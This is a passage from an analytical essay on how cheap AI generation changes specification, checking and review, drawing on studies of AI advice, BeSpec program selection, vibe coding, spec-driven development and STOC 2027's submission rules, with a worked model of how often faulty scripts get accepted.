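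Reasons written by the AI system can have the opposite effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the system provided links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Disagreement between several candidates might also give readers a reason to doubt an answer.

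### One candidate or several

More candidates leave less time to check each one, but they could also make people more critical, as three designs did in Tohidi and colleagues' experiment. Few experiments with language models have varied the number of outputs, and those that did were mostly about advice and interpretation.

In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to analyse three poems by picking out features, such as a striking phrase, and explaining their effect. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work alone, with one AI interpretation of each poem, or with three. People in the group with three saw one interpretation from the start and could click to see the others. Trained graders scored the quality of people's own interpretations from 1 to 5.

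| | No AI interpretation | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average quality of people's interpretations | 1.65 | 2.52 | 2.25 |
| Share of time with the cursor on the poem | 13.5% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| Share of time with the cursor on the AI text | 0% | 15.1% | 18.8% |
| Responses identical to an AI interpretation | none | 15.4% | 14.4% |

Having three interpretations of a poem helped people no more than having one, and perhaps slightly less. People with three available looked at only the first in 42.1 percent of cases, at two in 12.3 percent, and at all three in 45.6 percent, an average of about two per poem. They spent roughly 9 percent of their time on each interpretation they opened, compared with 15 percent for people who had only one.

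The second link predicts this pattern of slightly more attention in total and less for each candidate. The evidence is only suggestive, because people can read a text without putting the cursor on it. The participants were also using the interpretations to write their own, and did not have to decide whether any was acceptable.

Participants chose how many interpretations to open. Those who opened all three wrote better analyses than those who opened only one, with average scores of 2.46 and 1.91, but people more interested in the task may have opened more. Some participants deliberately left the others closed. One felt that the AI was "a threat that I had to do better than" and avoided its text to stay independent.

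People with AI interpretations also spent a smaller share of their time on the poem, whether they had one or three. Having any AI text made more difference to this share than having several. Some of the drop was inevitable because reading the AI text took time. But it matters because readers can only check an interpretation against the poem, just as reviewers can only check a deletion script against the retention policy.

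Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, randomly assigned 260 people one, three or five AI advisers. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered first, then read the advice and could change their answer. Every adviser was right in exactly 70 percent of the cases.

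Accuracy rose from 71 to 74 percent on the income task and from 64 to 68 percent on the dating task when people had three advisers instead of one. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not differ significantly, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. When five advisers split three to two, their advice did not measurably improve people's answers.

Agreement among the advisers could be harmful. In the income prediction task, people whose first answer was correct kept it 60 percent of the time when two of their three advisers were wrong, but only 21 percent of the time when all three were. The other two tasks had similar gaps. Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the advisers agreed, so the unanimous mistakes may have come in cases where the wrong answer was more tempting. Even so, the result suggests that if all ten of the manager's scripts omit legal holds, she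 may take their agreement as a sign that nothing is missing.

The advice experiment cannot show whether people skim when they have more to read, because participants had to pass a short attention check on each adviser's explanation. A smaller study, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), compared showing one GPT-4 answer with showing ten answers to the same question. It had 19 participants, nearly all graduate students. According to *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the smaller study found that a single answer encourages undue trust, while several help people understand that the model's output varies. Lower trust may lead people to check more carefully, but it does not show that they do.

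Reif and colleagues also interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. These researchers often generated five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt, but found it overwhelming to read them as one long list. The team then built a tool that merges the outputs into a diagram, with shared wording drawn as a single path that branches where the outputs differ. Across three studies with 131 people, the diagram helped people judge which of two sets of outputs was more varied, but a plain list worked better for finding specific differences. With a diagram, the manager might quickly see that eight of her ten scripts are nearly the same, but she would still have to read the code to learn what they do.

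None of these experiments varied the number of finished candidates with known faults that people received before deciding which to accept. They provide only indirect evidence on how the number of candidates affects false acceptance.

### Choosing a program or correcting the specification

If people struggle to examine ten or twenty candidates, a machine could choose for them. This works well when the candidates are programs, because a computer can run them all and compare the results. *BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic selection with a method that also corrects the specification.

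One of their examples is a puzzle in which the program must say whether a player can remove every number from a list. The player may remove a number only if it isn't divisible by its position plus one. The instructions don't say whether the remaining numbers move up after a removal, and this can change the answer. In the list 1, 3, the player can remove the 1 because it isn't divisible by 2. If the 3 then moves up to position one, the player can remove it too, so the answer is yes. If the 3 stays in position two, the player can't remove it because it is divisible by 3, so the answer is no.

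BeSpec has a language model rewrite the instructions as a list of requirements and predict how a correct program should behave. It then generates up to 20 programs, runs them and compares their behaviour with the predictions. If a mismatch seems to come from an unclear or missing requirement, the system rewrites or adds it and generates new programs. In the puzzle, it adds the rule that the remaining numbers move up after each removal.

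Xu and colleagues tested whether generating many programs would have been enough without correcting the specification. For each of three models, they took 40 programming problems and generated 20 programs per problem. They then chose one program per problem automatically, using either of two methods that favour the answers most of the programs agree on. These methods solved 25 to 26 percent fewer problems than the full BeSpec system with Qwen3-Coder and 27 to 40 percent fewer with GLM-4.7-Flash. With GPT-5-mini, the strongest of the three models, they solved only 5 to 6 percent fewer, a difference of one or two problems on a set of 40.

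This is probably because programs from one model can share a misunderstanding, in which case choosing the most common answer favours the mistake. A stronger model misunderstands less often, so selection alone does nearly as well. BeSpec also selects a program at the end, so the experiment compares selection alone with selection plus a better specification.

Generating more programs had a modest and uneven effect in BeSpec. With Qwen3-Coder, raising the number of programs from 2 to 20 increased the share of problems solved from 34.5 to 42.4 percent on one problem set, but only from 44.6 to 45.5 percent on the most recent set.

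The results also partly support the rival view, because BeSpec uses disagreements among candidates to find gaps in the specification. But disagreement doesn't reveal every gap. In 10 of 120 runs that the researchers examined, all the candidates shared the same misreading, and the system detected it only because the problem came with a worked example. The researchers also found that corrections improved the specification in 55 of the runs and introduced an error in 12.

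Contest problems contain nearly all the information needed to solve them, even when the wording is ambiguous. But when a principal has left out a requirement altogether, such as legal holds, automatic correction would have to rely on a guess or on more information from the principal.

### How often a faulty candidate gets through

A short calculation shows how weak specifications and careless checking combine. Suppose that a share *p* of scripts is acceptable, that the manager always accepts an acceptable script, and that she wrongly accepts a faulty one with probability *f*. She checks one script at a time and stops when one passes. On each check she accepts an acceptable script with probability *p*, accepts a faulty one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, or rejects the script and moves on. The probability that the script she ends up with is faulty is therefore

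(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For example, if 24 out of 100 scripts are acceptable and she misses three in ten of the faulty ones, the 24 acceptable scripts and about 23 of the 76 faulty ones would pass, so nearly half of the scripts that pass would be faulty. The table uses the unrounded shares of acceptable scripts from the earlier model of how long to spend specifying.

| Share of scripts acceptable | She misses 1 in 10 faulty scripts | She misses 3 in 10 faulty scripts |
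| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.72 | 4% | 11% |
| 0.41 | 12% | 30% |
| 0.24 | 24% | 49% |

The top row is for the careful specification, used when scripts take an hour to generate. The bottom row is for the brief one, used when scripts are instant and take a minute to check. Once the manager can miss some faults, the brief specification puts her at risk of accepting many more faulty scripts, so a longer one may be worth the time.

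The effects of the two problems multiply. The odds that an accepted script is faulty are *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*. Moving from the top row to the bottom multiplies these odds by eight, and missing three times as many faulty scripts triples them, so together they multiply the odds by 24. To keep the risk at 4 percent with the brief specification, the manager could miss only about one in 80 faulty scripts.

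Careless checking also looks efficient. With the brief specification, a manager who catches every fault has to check 4.2 scripts on average before she accepts one. A manager who misses three in ten faulty scripts has to check only 2.1, so she will seem more productive unless somebody finds the faults later.

Generating a larger batch does not reduce the risk. If she checks ten scripts and picks at random among those that pass, the formula stays the same.

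Picking the script that seems best can do better than this, as long as her impression tracks quality closely enough. *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, a theoretical paper from 2025, examines a similar problem, the search for a compatible person. It compares judging two people accurately with letting an error-prone AI system search through 10,000. The large search does better if only a few characteristics matter, but in the paper's numerical example, the two accurate judgments do better once the number of characteristics reaches about 150.

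Wu found an extreme case while testing reward models, each of which chose the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. A model trained on data with half of the labels reversed, which left it nothing useful to learn, chose no better than chance. Yet the scores it gave its chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew. A developer who looked only at those scores would have thought that generating more answers improved the results.

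The formula assumes that acceptable candidates always pass, but Tao and colleagues' students accepted only 81 percent of sound suggestions, along with 65 percent of flawed ones, when they didn't have to give reasons. When they did, they accepted 86 percent of sound suggestions and 41 percent of flawed ones. Multiplying *p* in the denominator by the share of acceptable candidates that pass corrects for this. If the manager judged scripts as the students judged suggestions, and only 24 percent of the scripts were acceptable, 72 percent of those she accepted without giving reasons would be faulty. Requiring reasons would reduce the faulty share to 60 percent. If 72 percent of the scripts were acceptable, the faulty share would fall to 24 percent even without requiring reasons, and to 16 percent with them.

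These figures are only illustrative, since a professional checking a script that could destroy records should do better than a student on an ungraded exercise. But they suggest that stricter checking cannot easily make up for a weak specification. Requiring reasons also slows each check, which under the earlier model is another reason to spend longer on the specification.

The value of *f* can also vary by type of fault. The manager might catch nearly every script that leaves names in the log but miss every one that ignores legal holds. For a fault she never looks for, *f* is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − *p*, the same risk as picking a script at random. If none of the scripts checks for legal holds, *p* is zero, and she will accept a faulty script no matter how many she generates.

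## Cheap generation at work: coding agents and paper submissions, 2025 and 2026

Most people in the experiments so far worked on tasks that researchers gave them. Programmers who use coding agents and scientists who submit papers have their own reasons to do good work, and since 2025 both groups have been able to produce far more work. Logs, surveys and submission counts show that some programmers check agents' code lightly and that conference reviewers have more to judge. This evidence can't show that easier generation weakened anyone's specifications, because nobody recorded what the same people would have written if each attempt had been much harder to generate.

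### Vibe coding

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) defines it as producing software by describing goals in ordinary language and prompting repeatedly, with minimal review of the code. The researchers extracted 518 descriptions of the practice from 101 blog posts, articles and reports. Of the 132 that concerned checking the code, 36 percent described skipping the checks, 18 percent described trusting the code without verifying it, and 10 percent described asking the AI to find its own mistakes. In 29 percent, people tested or edited the code by hand.

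Fawzy and colleagues searched for signs of vibe coding, such as little or no testing, and excluded experienced developers who supervised the code carefully. These percentages therefore don't show how common it is for people who program with AI to skip checks.

The same researchers, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, then surveyed 162 vibe coders for *From Prompting to Verification* (2026). A third were professional developers, a third novices and a third people with no training in programming. All three groups tended to agree that they planned tasks before prompting and defined tests or other checks in advance. About 45 percent of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and only the untrained group included anyone who never did. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, so the untrained users seem to have known about the risks but been less able to deal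 with them. People who did more programming without AI also checked more often. The answers are self-reported, and people may overstate how much they plan.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents. They counted a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the developer finally saved to the project. Vibe coding made up 41 percent of sessions, and its share grew from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over half in recent months. This definition doesn't take into account how much of the code the developer read.

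These developers corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure, after about 46 percent of prompts, whether or not they were vibe coding. They put more effort into prompting when they were vibe coding. The sparse opening requests that Kim and colleagues described came from an earlier version of this collection, so some of those developers probably supplied the missing requirements later, as the rival view implies.

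In the logged vibe coding sessions, developers kept 65 percent of the lines the agent wrote, compared with 56 percent in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's code may have been better or the developers less critical. An automatic scan found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 where developer and agent shared the writing and 0.12 where the developer wrote everything. The higher rate in vibe-coded work makes better code a less likely reason that developers kept more of it, although the sessions may have differed in what people were building. The developers had also agreed to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

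Tests let a developer check code without reading it. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) examined 335 GitHub projects whose creators described them as vibe-coded and found that 52.8 percent contained tests. About 90 percent of popular projects did, but popular projects have more reason to include tests because many people use them. Among projects similar to the vibe-coded ones in age, activity and popularity, the share was 57.0 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of these similar projects may also be AI-assisted, since the paper cites an estimate that over 75 percent of new GitHub projects use coding agents.

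The share of vibe-coded projects with tests rose from 42.9 percent of those created in 2025 to 72.2 percent of those created in October and November 2026. Agents often write tests without being asked, so this rise doesn't necessarily mean that developers now specify more. A test that an agent derives from its own code compares the code with itself, which is the weakness Zietsman described in AI code review. If the insurance manager's script ignores legal holds, a test that checks whether it deletes every account closed more than seven years ago will still pass.

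The manager also wanted a log of every deletion, and developers rarely state requirements of this kind. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined 4,550 code changes proposed by agents and found no instructions about logging for 98.7 percent of them. When developers did give such instructions, the agents failed to follow them 67 percent of the time, though that figure is based on only about 60 changes. Many of the other changes may not have needed logging, so the 98.7 percent figure doesn't measure how often developers forgot to ask for it.

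People also choose vibe coding for work where mistakes matter less. In the 2026 survey, 65 percent of the untrained users did it as a hobby or for creative projects, and 17 percent used it for production work. Checking a hobby project lightly may be sensible. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and rated the evidence on short-term quality and defects as weak.

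### Writing the specification first

In 2025 GitHub released Spec Kit and Amazon released Kiro, two tools for specification-driven development, in which a developer approves a written specification before an agent writes any code.

Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, list Spec Kit's four stages as Specify, Plan, Tasks and Implement. According to *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), people review and refine the result of each stage before starting the next. Kiro similarly takes the user through requirements, design and tasks before it generates code. The manager's script might go through these stages:

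| Purpose | Spec Kit | Kiro | Example for the retention script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say what the software must do | Specify | Requirements | Keep every record under a legal hold |
| Decide how to build it | Plan | Design | Read the legal department's list before each run |
| Divide up the work | Tasks | Tasks | Write the hold check, then the dry run, then the deletion |
| Write the code | Implement | Code generation | The agent completes the tasks |

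The method has spread quickly. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub projects, and 92 percent of the files first appeared in 2026. One account, which generates apps automatically, produced 13,749 of the projects.

Agents can draft a specification in minutes, which makes specifications much less work to write. But the draft is also generated output, and someone has to evaluate it before any code exists. A manager who types one sentence and gets back four pages of requirements can accept them as carelessly as she might accept a script. If the draft omits legal holds, checking the script against it will not reveal the omission.

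An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that specifications therefore need their own review. When an agent follows a flawed specification, the code can look coherent and pass every check. The article recommends giving the draft to a second agent and asking how a program could meet the written criteria but violate the intent. That could expose an ambiguity about when the seven years start. The second agent could raise legal holds only if it knew that insurers face them.

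### Who reads a drafted specification

Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had made specification tools. Most of the other 13 read specifications only partially or had other agents review them. Those who read every specification in full typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. Nearly all interviewees checked the finished code mainly with tests that agents had written. So an agent can write the specification, the code and the tests without anyone examining any of them closely.

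Public records give a similar impression. In 266 active projects, 98.3 percent of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5 percent of the comments on particular lines. These records can't confirm the impression, because people may have read the files without commenting or discussed them elsewhere.

Drafts can also be needlessly hard to read. Most of the tool makers wanted a specification to state only what the software must do, but an estimated 77.6 percent of the files also explained how to build it. This detail may help the agent, but the manager would have to search through file paths and database tables to find the rule about legal holds.

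In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had to build an application with agents and write each specification before its code. Agents committed 69 percent of the 277 specifications. The students declared 1 percent as handwritten and did not state the origin of the rest. One prompt to an agent was just "you can write the spec". Of the 33 students who answered a survey, a third agreed that the specification was truly theirs, and about half agreed that it described the system they wanted.

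The typical student read 30 percent of the generated code before committing it. That figure doesn't cover the specifications, which averaged about 14,500 words per project and would have taken roughly an hour to read. The typical student spent eight hours on the whole assignment.

The assignment discouraged careful reading, however, because students had one week to produce at least 100,000 lines of code. Only three teams reached the target, all with generated code that their applications never used. One of them also asked an agent for specifications dated from the start of the project, then rewrote the project's history so that the specifications seemed to come before the code. Pinto and colleagues discovered this from GitHub's activity records. An agent can easily write a specification after the code, which weakens it as proof of planning.

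Developers may also skip specifications where they would be most useful. Most of the tool users who explained their choice to Agarwal and colleagues decided by the size or complexity of the task, and they often skipped specifications for one-off scripts. A few practitioners decided by risk instead. If the manager went by size or complexity, she would not write a specification for her script, which might be only a page long but could destroy evidence in a lawsuit.

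### Whether fixed specifications repeat old failures

A specification approved before any code exists may miss requirements that only building reveals. Boehm's 1984 comparison gives this objection some support, because the teams that specified first built programs that were harder to use. Some of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees also said that their intentions kept developing as they built. Some found that drafting with an agent clarified what they wanted, and one read each draft asking, "is that what I want?" People can therefore learn about their requirements from a draft specification, as the rival view says they do from a first program, and a draft takes less time to read than a program.

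The harm a fixed specification does depends on whether people revise it. In the student projects, only 12 percent of specifications changed after the agent began to implement them. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, 81.5 percent of specification files had a single recorded commit. That doesn't prove neglect, because OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, writes a new specification for each change and archives it when the change is complete. If the manager discovers legal holds in the third week, an agent can draft the amendment in minutes. The old objection is weaker now to the extent that it relied on revision being laborious.

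If old specifications stay in the project, an agent may follow a rule that no longer applies. The O'Reilly article recommends deleting detailed plans once the code and tests have replaced them. For exploratory work, it suggests specifying boundaries instead of results. The manager could write "never delete a record under a legal hold" and leave the other decisions until she has seen a dry run.

The article also argues that software teams had always "used implementation cost as a crude forcing function", because slow human work exposed vague requirements. In this account, reviewers and testers noticed gaps in requests along the way, though the requests were not necessarily better written when programming was expensive. An agent that builds the whole program in a morning removes many of these chances to notice gaps, and it rarely asks questions that would make up for them. In the SWE-chat logs,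 the agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns. The article's history is plausible, but it gives no data on how specifications have changed.

It is also unclear how much specification-driven development improves the software. Most practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study found that it made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that after months of using the method, they "couldn't prove it improved the code."

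### When someone else does the checking

At work, people often pass what they generate to someone else to judge. Tate and Yang, of Victoria University of Wellington, write that the creator of a document used to do about 80 percent of the work and now does less than 20 percent, leaving the rest to the reviewer.

Those shares alone don't show that reviewers are overloaded. Suppose a report used to take 40 hours to write and 10 to review. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, the reviewer's share of the total time rises from 20 to 95 percent, even though she still spends 10 hours. She has more to do only if more reports arrive or each one needs more correction. Tate and Yang describe both, and they report burnout and high turnover among reviewers in the organisations they spoke with, but they give no count of reports or hours.

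Dividing the work also changes how much specifying is worthwhile for the person who does it. In the earlier model, the manager generated and checked her own scripts, so she bore all the consequences of a weak specification. Suppose instead that a creator needs one minute to generate a report and a reviewer needs an hour to check it, with the model's other assumptions unchanged.

| | Creator minimises own time | Creator minimises total time |
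| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent specifying (minutes) | 3.2 | 24.7 |
| Average number of attempts | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Creator's total time (minutes) | 7 | 26 |
| Reviewer's total time (minutes) | 250 | 84 |

Specifying less saves the creator 19 minutes and adds almost three hours to the reviewer's work. Creators would specify less even if they were neither lazy nor mistaken about their own interests. An organisation could counter this by charging the reviewer's hours to the creator's budget.

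### Submissions to STOC 2027

Scientific conferences have the same division of labour, and they publish submission numbers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. Its organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable forecast for 2027, but STOC's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 members of the 2027 programme committee, compared with 8 if submissions had stayed at 800. *Explaining the New Policies* also reports increases of 50 and 66 percent at two other theory conferences, and a rise from 20,000 to 60,000 submissions at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

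These counts are good evidence that each reviewer has more to review. They don't show whether authors thought less before generating their papers, or whether reviewers read each paper less closely. The extra papers aren't necessarily bad, either. STOC's organisers expect many mediocre ones, but they also say that AI tools make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. An author can therefore submit a correct and valuable proof without being able to answer questions about it.

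STOC responded with several new rules, including a limit of five submissions per author in its *Call for Papers*. A researcher whose AI system produces twenty papers therefore has to do some of the judging by choosing among them. But the limit doesn't make the first five any harder to produce, and it can't restrain a large number of people who submit one or two each. At five papers each, 333 people working alone could have filled the whole list. ICLR allows 20 papers per author but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in its field.

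STOC also requires a video for every paper. Under its *Author Video Instructions*, at least one human author appears on screen and spends 20 to 30 minutes explaining the problem, the results and the main ideas of the proofs. The organisers treat a paper as withdrawn if its video did not arrive by November 16, two weeks after the paper deadline. Their stated aim is to ensure that authors understand their results and can present them.

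The video also makes submission take effort again, especially for those who understand their submissions least. Someone who spent months on a proof can probably prepare a talk in an afternoon, while someone who got the proof from a model yesterday has to learn it first. Joshi and Vogel's button, by contrast, imposed the same wait on any two prompts of equal length, however much thought had gone into them.

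An author could still get around the requirement by reading out an explanation that a model wrote, because STOC lets authors use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. Watching every video would take the committee roughly 700 hours, and reviewers don't have to watch any. But reviewers may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor, so authors can't safely assume that nobody will watch.

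STOC calls its rules experiments, but it introduced them together and applied them to everyone. It also removed authors' anonymity and made all submissions public, which may deter people from submitting work they would not want to defend. If submissions fall next year, the organisers won't be able to tell which rule was responsible. They could learn more by counting how many of the 1,665 papers never got a video and asking those papers' authors why.
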